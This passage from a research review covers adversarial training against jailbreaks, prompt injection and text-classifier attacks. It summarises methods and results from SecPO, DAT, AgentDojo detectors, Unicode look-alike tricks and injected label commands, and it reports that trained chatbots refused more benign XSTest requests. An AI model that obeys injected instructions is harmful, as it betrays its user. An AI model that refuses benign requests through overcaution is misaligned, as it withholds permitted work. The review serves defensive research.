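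Discrete training takes far longer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) state in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-guided token attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 GPU-hours. They instead used a search in which one language model proposes attacks and another scores the results. Training a model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Their data and task differ from Fu and Wang's, so comparing the two training times gives only a rough estimate of the saving.

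Attacks also take up much of the compute in continuous training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step attack on a model's hidden vectors uses about two-thirds of it. To reduce this, they run the attack on a copy of the classifier with some of its neurons removed, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They also freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden vectors, which has 0.0118% as many parameters as the model. Together these changes cut the operations per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

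### A theory of why shifted embeddings help

It is not obvious that training on vectors that match no text should protect a model against text attacks. Fu and Wang offer a proof for a much simpler system, a linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains N examples, each a list of numbers with its answer, and the model must predict the answer for a new list.

During training, an adversary shifts the embedding of each worked example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. The expected error under attack is then at most a constant plus a term of the order of

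(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the limit. If σ_min is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves this term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17.

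This gives a reason to expect protection to carry over from embeddings to inputs, but the setting of the proof differs considerably from a real chatbot. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so the error need not fall as ε grows, and training with a different ε would also change the matrix. More importantly, the attacker in the proof changes numbers by small amounts, while a jailbreak swaps or adds whole tokens.

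Fu and Wang also used the formula to suggest penalising embedding matrices whose singular values differ widely. On Vicuna, this raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, while the token search succeeded slightly more often (16.4% instead of 12.6%). On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7% and one attack succeeded twice as often. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the new version gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The lower weight alone could preserve usefulness, and changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

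### Harmful requests that training never covered

Perturbing a request in the training set produces inputs close to that request, which does little for requests phrased in ways the set doesn't contain. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is why adversarially trained chatbots can withstand an optimised attack but comply with the same request in the past tense or in another language.

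Their method, DAT, generates more varied requests with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model can fill in prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, for a total of 1,600. They then applied continuous training to these prompts.

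The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviours for Llama3-8B. In the last row, a behaviour counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Continuous | MixAT | Diffusion prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | 39% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 30% | 13% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Random variations | 99% | 0% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
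| Original request, repeated | 33% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Diffusion prompts | 98% | 88% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| Any of the five | 100% | 88% | 77% | 88% | 36% |

The attacks in the first four rows rarely succeed against continuous training or MixAT, but a fifth attack breaks most behaviours under both. Adding attacked texts, as MixAT does, lowers the fifth attack's success by only 11 points compared with continuous training alone. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, 93% of behaviours were broken by at least one attack after continuous training, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

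The column for diffusion prompts without perturbations is the most useful for choosing between training on text and training on embeddings. Training on varied text stopped most of the diffusion attacks, including some that continuous training missed, but left the model open to random variations. Continuous training blocked those variations completely.

The choice of training text also mattered. In a separate comparison with equal levels of compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on one effective prompt stopped 46%.

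DAT has an advantage in this test because it trains on the output of a diffusion model, and almost all of its lead comes from an attack that uses the same kind of prompts. It did slightly worse than plain continuous training against the token search. The harmful behaviours in the test came from a different benchmark, but DAT had trained on a similar style of attack, much as ASCC and DNE had trained with synonyms from the attacker's own list.

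All the trained models also complied with fewer requests on XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. On Llama3-8B, compliance fell from 66% to 46% with each of the three methods, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 75% to 54% with continuous training, 46% with DAT and 39% with MixAT.

### Fixed texts, searched texts and trainable vectors

Chen and colleagues tried continuous training against a different threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that the model reads for a user. The model should carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instruction.

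An existing defence, Meta-SecAlign, inserts instructions into training documents with a fixed template. It pairs each document with one response that follows the user's request and another that follows the injected instruction, then trains the model to prefer the first using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method.

For the continuous version, Chen and colleagues added ten artificial embeddings to each injected instruction and adjusted them by gradient steps to make the model more likely to follow the instruction. They tried three positions and two step counts with Llama-3.1-8B. The injection success rates below come from 9,160 test examples and six fixed ways of writing the injection. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

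| Training | Injection success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed texts | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random positions, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random positions, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
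| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six versions of the continuous approach beat the fixed texts. More steps made the model harder to fool but badly hurt its performance elsewhere, and the two versions that came closest to 1.8% lost between 8 and 21 points on MMLU-Pro. Chen and colleagues dropped the continuous approach and used discrete attacks for the rest of their work.

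But the 1.8% is a poor measure of security. When an attacker could test up to 800 injections per example and build on the best ones, the same model followed the injected instructions in 89.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues did not report how the continuous versions did under that kind of attack, so it is unclear which training would protect better against it. The trial also tested only one form of continuous training, which adds extra vectors instead of shifting the embeddings of existing words.

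Their discrete training searches for a strong injection for every example. In each round, a language model proposes eight candidates, the current version of the defended model responds to each, and another language model scores how far the defended model obeyed. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest candidate becomes the training text.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Six fixed attacks | Genetic search, 800 attempts | Tree search, 800 attempts | Trained attacker, 10 attempts |
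|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts, DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched texts, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched texts, SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

With the same DPO loss, training on searched texts slightly raised the success rate of fixed attacks, from 1.8% to 2.3%, but cut that of the genetic search by two-thirds. The continuous versions' results of 2.2% to 7.0% on fixed attacks don't show whether they improved similarly against the genetic search.

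The experiment in the last row changes the loss. DPO compares the trained model with the undefended model on the same injected document. The undefended model tends to obey the attacker there, so DPO keeps the trained model close to bad behaviour. SecPO instead compares the trained model with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean document. Neither loss reduced average performance on ordinary tasks, whereas performance fell in the continuous trials.

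Chen and colleagues then reused the searched texts, without running new attacks, to train Qwen3.6-27B. This took 56 GPU-hours (7 hours on 8 GPUs), about a fifth of the original compute, although the model is more than three times as large. The experiments with BERT gave little reason to trust this kind of offline augmentation, which uses examples made against a different model. With DPO, the genetic search still succeeded in 60.9% of cases, down from 93.7% with fixed texts. With SecPO, it succeeded in 13.3%, almost the same rate as for the model trained on fresh attacks. The SecPO loss seems to have compensated for much of the weakness of the old examples, though the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

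### Paraphrases against shifted sentence vectors

Another way to stop prompt injections is to remove the hidden instructions before they reach the model. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that classifies each sentence of a document as malicious or benign. A frozen encoder turns the sentence into a vector. It also encodes the user's request together with the document twice, once with the sentence and once without it, and the difference between the two resulting vectors shows how much the sentence changes the whole. Only a small network that takes these vectors as input needs training.

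They hardened this network in two ways. The first shifts the vectors of malicious sentences with a single gradient step that can change each number only slightly. The second has a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences, without checking whether the paraphrases fool the detector. A setting α controls the share of adversarial data, from none to all of it.

Varying α traded security against the number of tasks an AI agent could complete behind the detector. Paraphrases and shifted vectors gave nearly the same trade-off, though paraphrases usually kept slightly more of the agent's usefulness. Shifted vectors take less compute to produce because they need no calls to a language model. Of these studies, this one compares the two approaches most directly, but it used a small classifier with a fixed encoder, so it doesn't show what would happen if the perturbations could change a large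 model's own representations.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, attacks that adapted to the detector succeeded 8.0% of the time before adversarial training, compared with 52.5% for an agent with no defence. Adversarial training could reduce the 8.0% to zero with a modest loss of usefulness. The agent lost almost no usefulness on banking tasks, but on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub it lost a good deal for a small gain in security. As with Ivgi and Berant's random substitutions, text that nobody had optimised against the model was useful training data, here against attackers who did optimise.

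## Robustness against attacks not used in training

A developer who trains a model on one attack cannot control which attacks it will face later. An unseen attack is one used to test a model but not to generate its training data. It may search the same synonyms differently, take substitutes from another source, make a different kind of edit, or add text in a new place. Robustness tends to carry over less well the more the unseen attack differs from the one used in training, though it sometimes carries over poorly to a similar attack or well to a very different one.

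### A different search through the same synonyms

The smallest change from the attack used in training is to keep the synonyms and change only the search. Ivgi and Berant gave four searches the same filtered synonyms and a budget of 2,000 queries per text. The searches were TextFooler, their own best-first search (BFF), one that tries random versions of the text, and their version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. None of the models had trained on the genetic attack. The table shows BERT's accuracy on IMDB under each search.

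| Training method | Random versions | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Offline TextFooler | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Offline BFF | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Online random | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Online TextFooler | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Online BFF | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Online training with BFF added 27.8 points under the genetic attack, almost as much as the 29.1 points it added under BFF. The same model did at least as well under the TextFooler and random versions as models trained online on those two attacks. Within one attack space, training on a strong search therefore seems to protect against most of the adversarial examples that weaker searches can find.

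Online training on random versions added 25.5 points under the genetic attack but only 6.2 under TextFooler. The genetic attack also relies on random substitutions, so it may be closer to random sampling than to a greedy search.

Training with offline TextFooler generalized poorly to other attacks. It added 7.3 points under TextFooler and 2.6 under both BFF and the genetic attack, but subtracted 5.4 points under random versions. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so many of its examples contain few changes, and the training data may have included few heavily edited reviews.

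On BoolQ, online BFF raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 52.0% to 70.3%, and offline BFF raised it to 65.2%. But every attack in these tests used synonyms that could have appeared in training. Ivgi and Berant left attacks that use other substitutes to future work.

### Other sources of substitutes

Yoo and Qi's two attacks use the same search method, but A2T takes substitute words from counter-fitted embeddings, while A2T-MLM takes them from BERT's predictions for a masked position. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT before and after adversarial training.

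| Dataset | A2T attack, trained on A2T | A2T-MLM attack, trained on A2T | A2T-MLM attack, trained on A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 76.6% → 61.7% | 76.6% → 48.3% |
| MR | 20.9% → 13.2% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 37.7% → 24.7% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 47.1% → 27.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 77.9% → 76.7% | 77.9% → 37.1% |

On IMDB, training on A2T gave about half as much protection against A2T-MLM as training on A2T-MLM itself. On SNLI, it gave almost none, although it cut A2T's success rate by more than two-thirds. The comparison is imperfect because A2T-MLM also has looser constraints, and some of its edits probably change the correct label.

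Yoo and Qi then ran four published attacks on the same models. These are the success rates against BERT before and after training on A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
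| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T training lowered the attack success rate in 30 of 32 comparisons across BERT and RoBERTa, but by more than ten percentage points in only nine, seven of them on IMDB. Training on A2T-MLM raised the success rate in three further cases, including TextFooler on Yelp, where it rose from 55.9% to 67.7%.

The source of substitutes does not explain this pattern well. TextFooler uses the same counter-fitted embeddings as A2T, yet A2T training did not lower its success rate on Yelp and barely lowered it on MR. PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet instead, yet its success rate fell more than those of the other three attacks on every dataset except SNLI.

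The limits on each attack probably matter too. A2T can change only two words in a 20-word MR review, while TextFooler can change as many as it needs and has more neighbours to choose from. A model that has learnt to withstand two substitutions can still fail after five. This fits the weak results on short texts, but not the weak results on Yelp, where the reviews are long.

Robustness to attacks not used in training again looks far better when it is measured on stored examples that fooled the ordinary model than when new attacks are run against the adversarially trained model. On Yelp, the A2T-trained model correctly classified 87.2% of the stored TextFooler examples, but new TextFooler attacks succeeded slightly more often against it than against the ordinary model. On SNLI, the A2T-trained model correctly classified 39.8% of the stored PWWS examples, but the success rate of new PWWS attacks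 fell by only one percentage point.

### From typos to look-alike letters

Synonyms and typos have little in common, and Morris and colleagues had already found that training an LSTM on typos barely helped it against TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, studied kinds of edit that are more alike. They trained BERT to detect spam in text messages and tested it with nine kinds of edit to spam. The visible edits change one character in a common spam word or replace the whole word, and they leave links and phone numbers unchanged. The others insert invisible characters, substitute lookalike letters from other alphabets, or reverse the order in which a phone displays the text.

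One model trained on only two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, while another trained on the full range. The table shows the share of edited spam each model caught for the seven kinds of edit the first model did not train on.

| Edit | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two kinds | Trained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
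| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Symbol for a letter, as in "fr3e" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely between similar edits but poorly to edits that use letters from other alphabets. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the visible edits and a gap of 2.3 points amounts to only a handful of messages.

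The second half depends on how transfer is measured. The study treats letters from other alphabets as the case where transfer failed, and the 19.8-point gap there is by far the largest. But training on the other two kinds of edit also helped most with these letters. It raised detection by 38.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the full training, compared with half for spaces inside words.

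Salman and colleagues tested every model on the same stored messages and did not create new attacks against the retrained models. A spammer who could test messages on the detector would probably get more of them through. Letters from other alphabets are also a practical threat, because they arrived intact when the researchers sent edited messages between real phones. The invisible characters also arrived intact, but the reversed text did not.

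### Edited passages and inserted sentences

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested several training methods against several attacks, running every attack anew on each trained model. Their models score texts instead of labelling them. One is a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters, which sorts passages by how well they answer a search query.

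Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. They use simple edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen by gradient (HotFlip), or words proposed by a language model. The search runs for up to 512 steps, testing 256 candidates at each one and keeping the best 16. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score rises at all.

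For the three editing attacks, the table gives the average number of edits needed, counting failed attacks as 512 edits, so higher is better. For inserted sentences, it gives the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Training method | Simple edits | HotFlip | Language-model words | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
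| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on one editing attack protected the reranker fairly well against the others. Training on simple edits, which can be generated without gradients, raised the number of HotFlip swaps needed for a successful attack from 62 to 106. Training with embedding perturbations protected less well against other attacks. None of these methods helped much against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits.

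That last result did not hold for every model, and even the direction of transfer can differ between models that face the same attacks. In a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, training on inserted text raised the number of simple edits needed for an attack to succeed from 98 to 163. Training on embedding perturbations raised it to 148.

Combining the methods gave the reranker close to the best result in every column except HotFlip, where specialised training did better. Average ranking quality also rose, from 61.5 to 62.4 on a 100-point scale. To limit computation, Tamber and colleagues picked one discrete edit at random for each passage and applied embedding perturbations to every passage. Training still took about 40 hours on four GPUs.

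The attacks still succeeded most of the time. Even after combined training, simple edits pushed 80.8% of the irrelevant passages to the top, compared with 94.2% before. Such figures depend heavily on the attacker's budget. For another model, a retriever trained on simple edits, the success rate fell only from 99.7% to 94.8%, while the average number of edits rose from 63 to 161. Tamber and colleagues found that a search with fewer candidates and at most 128 steps made a retriever look much more robust, presumably because many attacks that would have succeeded with more steps ran out first.

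A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which amounts to an unseen attack that nobody designed. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone combined adversarial training. In one setting, a judge model rated the second chatbot's answers better in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%. A reward model with stronger adversarial training gave a similar advantage, even though it fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than the ordinary one did, so better accuracy on that data alone does not explain the result.

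### Sentences added to a paragraph

Robin Jia and Percy Liang warned about narrow training in 2017, before most of the attacks in this literature existed. Their attack, AddSent, targets models that answer questions by picking a phrase from a paragraph. At the end of the paragraph, it adds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. For a question about who won one final, the added sentence might name the winner of another.

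Training on such paragraphs protected the model mainly against the form of attack used in training. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) cites the original result, in which training raised the model's F1 score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Most of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock of wrong answers. The model had apparently learnt to ignore the last sentence and to reject the wrong answers it had seen before.

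Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tested newer models on AddSent and varied the share of attacked paragraphs in the training mix. Before adversarial training, a small model with 14 million parameters answered 54.0% of AddSent questions exactly right. This rose to 66.6% when 20% of the mix came from AddSent, but fell below 54.0% when the share reached 30%. Even at the best setting, accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 78.2% to 62.9%.

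A model with 110 million parameters did not show this trade-off. When AddSent examples made up a fifth of its training mix, its score rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on ordinary questions. These gains may be overstated because AddSent contains several versions of many questions, and a split that does not keep the versions together would let a model train on questions that reappear in the test set.

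Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tried varying the training set by adding 715 paragraphs with four other kinds of misleading sentence: hedged restatements, wrong names, negations and wrong numbers. Accuracy on AddSent fell from 66.6% to 63.5% for the small model and from 88.4% to 86.1% for the larger one. They suggest that developers should prioritize larger models over varied data.

The experiment cannot support that advice for unseen attacks, because AddSent was the only attack in the test. Adding other kinds of sentence leaves a smaller part of the training for AddSent itself, so a small loss on AddSent is to be expected. Jia and Liang had asked whether a model trained this way also resists other attacks, and answering that for the more varied training would need a second test like theirs.

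Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against meaningless strings added to the end of a text, then tested them with strings in other positions. Larger models often remained robust to strings inserted within the text, but robustness to strings at the start was unreliable.

### Whole families of attack kept out of training

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) decided before running any experiment that training could use four families of attacks and that the rest were for testing only. They attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each named option in a list, such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral". An attacker who wants "neutral" might add to the text a command to answer "neutral", or a claim that a reviewer has already confirmed that label.

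Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary rows plus 761 attacked ones. A control model trained on 761 repeated rows in place of the attacked ones, which separates the effect of the attacks from that of longer training. The table gives the attack success rate against the control, then the change in percentage points for models trained on different attack families. It counts only texts that both models classify correctly without an attack.

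| Unseen attacks | Control | Trained on commands | Trained on character noise | Trained on neutral text | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commands and claims | 34.3% | −30.0 | −4.5 | −15.8 | −30.0 |
| Disguised commands, repeated labels | 16.5% | −9.6 | −2.0 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Edited option list | 5.2% | −3.6 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| New neutral text | 17.0% | +0.4 | +6.2 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
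| Unicode tricks | 34.7% | −2.2 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |

Attacks in the fourth family, which has no column of its own, put the option's name into the text without a command, as in "Label: neutral". Training on them cut the success of new commands and claims by 29.1 points, about as much as training on commands did.

Robustness therefore carried over very well between inserted sentences with different wording, but hardly at all to Unicode tricks such as soft hyphens, full-width letters and combining accents. Training on character noise cut the success rate by only 5.8 points even for attacks in the same family. It also made the model more sensitive to new neutral text.

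A fall of 30 points is impressive compared with the weak transfer between word-substitution attacks, but the attacks here are simpler than word substitution. Khan and P wrote at most five templates for most families, and each template is a fixed string that does not adapt to the model. Language models produced all 566 test texts and their labels, and each adversarial fine-tune used only one random seed.

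### An attacker who can try many strings

Khan and P then considered an attacker who can choose the best of several unseen strings for each text. Against the model trained on all four families, the average string succeeded on 5.3% of texts. Choosing the best of five random strings raised the success rate to 15.0%, the best of ten to 26.2%, and the best of all 34 to 57.9%.

A low average can grow this way because the attacker needs only one success. If each string had an independent 5.3% chance on every text, at least one of 34 would succeed with probability

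1 − (1 − 0.053)³⁴ ≈ 84%

The measured 57.9% is lower because the strings tend to succeed on the same texts. Even so, a defence that stops about 95% of attempts left more than half of the texts vulnerable to an attacker with 34 attempts. The strings were selected after their results were known, but an attacker who can see the model's probabilities could come close to this result by testing the strings in turn.

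Adversarial training still helped against this attacker. The best of 34 strings succeeded on 87.0% of texts against a Laya model trained without the 761 attacked rows.

### Shared weak words

One explanation for transfer is that attacks with different searches exploit the same words. Once a model learns that "spotless" is praise, substituting that word should no longer fool it, whichever search finds the substitution. Ivgi and Berant's results fit this explanation well, since robustness carried over almost completely when the synonyms stayed the same. The TextDefender results also fit, since giving defenders the attackers' synonym list added 11 to 16 points.

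The results from Laya are clearer because Khan and P tested the parts of an injected command separately. Against the released model, a command that named no option succeeded on 5.2% of texts, while an option's name alone succeeded on 22.2%. A sentence stating that the answer was definitely not that option succeeded on 31.9%. Much of the attack's effect came from the option's name, which would explain why training on commands also protected against names alone, and training on names alone also protected against commands.

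To look for a more general effect inside BERT, Yoo and Qi measured how far the edits made by six attacks moved the vector that BERT uses to summarise a text. After A2T training, the average distance was smaller for all six. But they measured this on stored examples that had fooled the ordinary model, and a new search against the A2T-trained model might find other edits that still move its vector.

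### Tokenization

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model reads it. If an attack replaces a Latin "e" in "free" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, the word looks the same to a reader, but the tokenizer may split it into tokens that the model has rarely seen together. Training on synonym swaps, such as "superb" for "great", does not help the model handle these tokens.

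Khan and P found strong support for this account. Across 16 character edits, Laya generally lost more correct answers when an edit added more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for one of their fine-tuned versions. That version lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was inserted after every character, but only 2.6% with a character that reverses the display order, which adds almost no tokens.

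In the spam study, BERT still caught 94.9% of messages with invisible characters before any adversarial training. The two studies inserted different amounts of these characters, but the tokenizers probably explain much of the difference in results, because BERT's standard tokenizer discards many invisible characters before it splits the text. If so, the spam detector learned little about unusual encodings from training on those characters, which may be one reason it remained weaker on letters from other alphabets.

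Models that split text differently fail on different messages. On spam with letters from other alphabets, an ordinary LSTM caught 72.4% and BERT caught 41.3%. Salman and colleagues combined the LSTM and BERT with a third model, fastText, and flagged a message if any of the three did. Without adversarial training, this caught 83.4% of those messages, more than the 79.7% caught by the BERT model trained on two kinds of edit. The combination also raises more false alarms than BERT alone, because the LSTM wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate messages and BERT 0.3%.

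Cleaning the text can defend against Unicode tricks better than training does. Khan and P wrote a filter that converts look-alike letters to their normal forms and removes invisible characters. It cut the tricks' success rate from 34.9% to 1.5%, while training on all four families cut it by three percentage points. However, they wrote this filter knowing which tricks they would test. A filter written only from the training families left the success rate at 23.7%.

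### Memorised patterns

A model can also pass a robustness test by learning to recognise the attack. Jia and Liang's model did this when it learnt to discount the last sentence of a paragraph. Training Laya on neutral text, such as a notice about a mailing address, nearly halved the success of new commands and claims, although that text contained no commands. Laya may likewise have learnt to discount text added to the original.

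That habit is useful when attackers attach their commands to the beginning or end, but it would offer less protection against commands placed in the middle. Khan and P report the effect of position only for two Laya models without the extra training, and commands worked best at the end against both. Testing the same positions on the model trained on neutral text would help show whether it learnt to ignore commands or only text attached at the beginning or end.

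The commands' wording seems to matter less than their position in these experiments. Laya did not fail on new commands, as it would have if it had memorised the five used in training. The evidence on word substitutions is more mixed. Offline TextFooler training helped mainly against TextFooler, while online BFF training helped against every search in its attack space. Repeatedly attacking a changing model may leave fewer simple patterns to memorise, but BFF is also the stronger search, so either or both could explain the difference.

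### Rewriting the text before classifying it

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that most defences protect text at only one level (characters, words or sentences). They look for properties that attacks share at every level. The attacker has to preserve the message's meaning, and the detector must have classified the original correctly, because otherwise the attacker would have had no reason to edit it.

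One method uses a language model to rewrite each incoming message several times without changing its meaning. The detector scores the message and the rewrites, and the method averages the scores. Suppose the detector gives an edited threat a 20% probability of being harmful and gives each of four rewrites 80%. The average is 68%, so the message is flagged even if the detector's training data didn't include that kind of edit.

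Chai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision, and this bound rises with the number of rewrites. In practice, rewrites of one message are similar, so a detector that handles the subject poorly may get all of them wrong. The full system also combines several detectors, gives more weight to those likely to be right about a particular message, and still includes adversarial training. It improved detection of hate speech, rumours and extremist content under both known and new attacks, but it has to use a language model and run each detector several times for every message.
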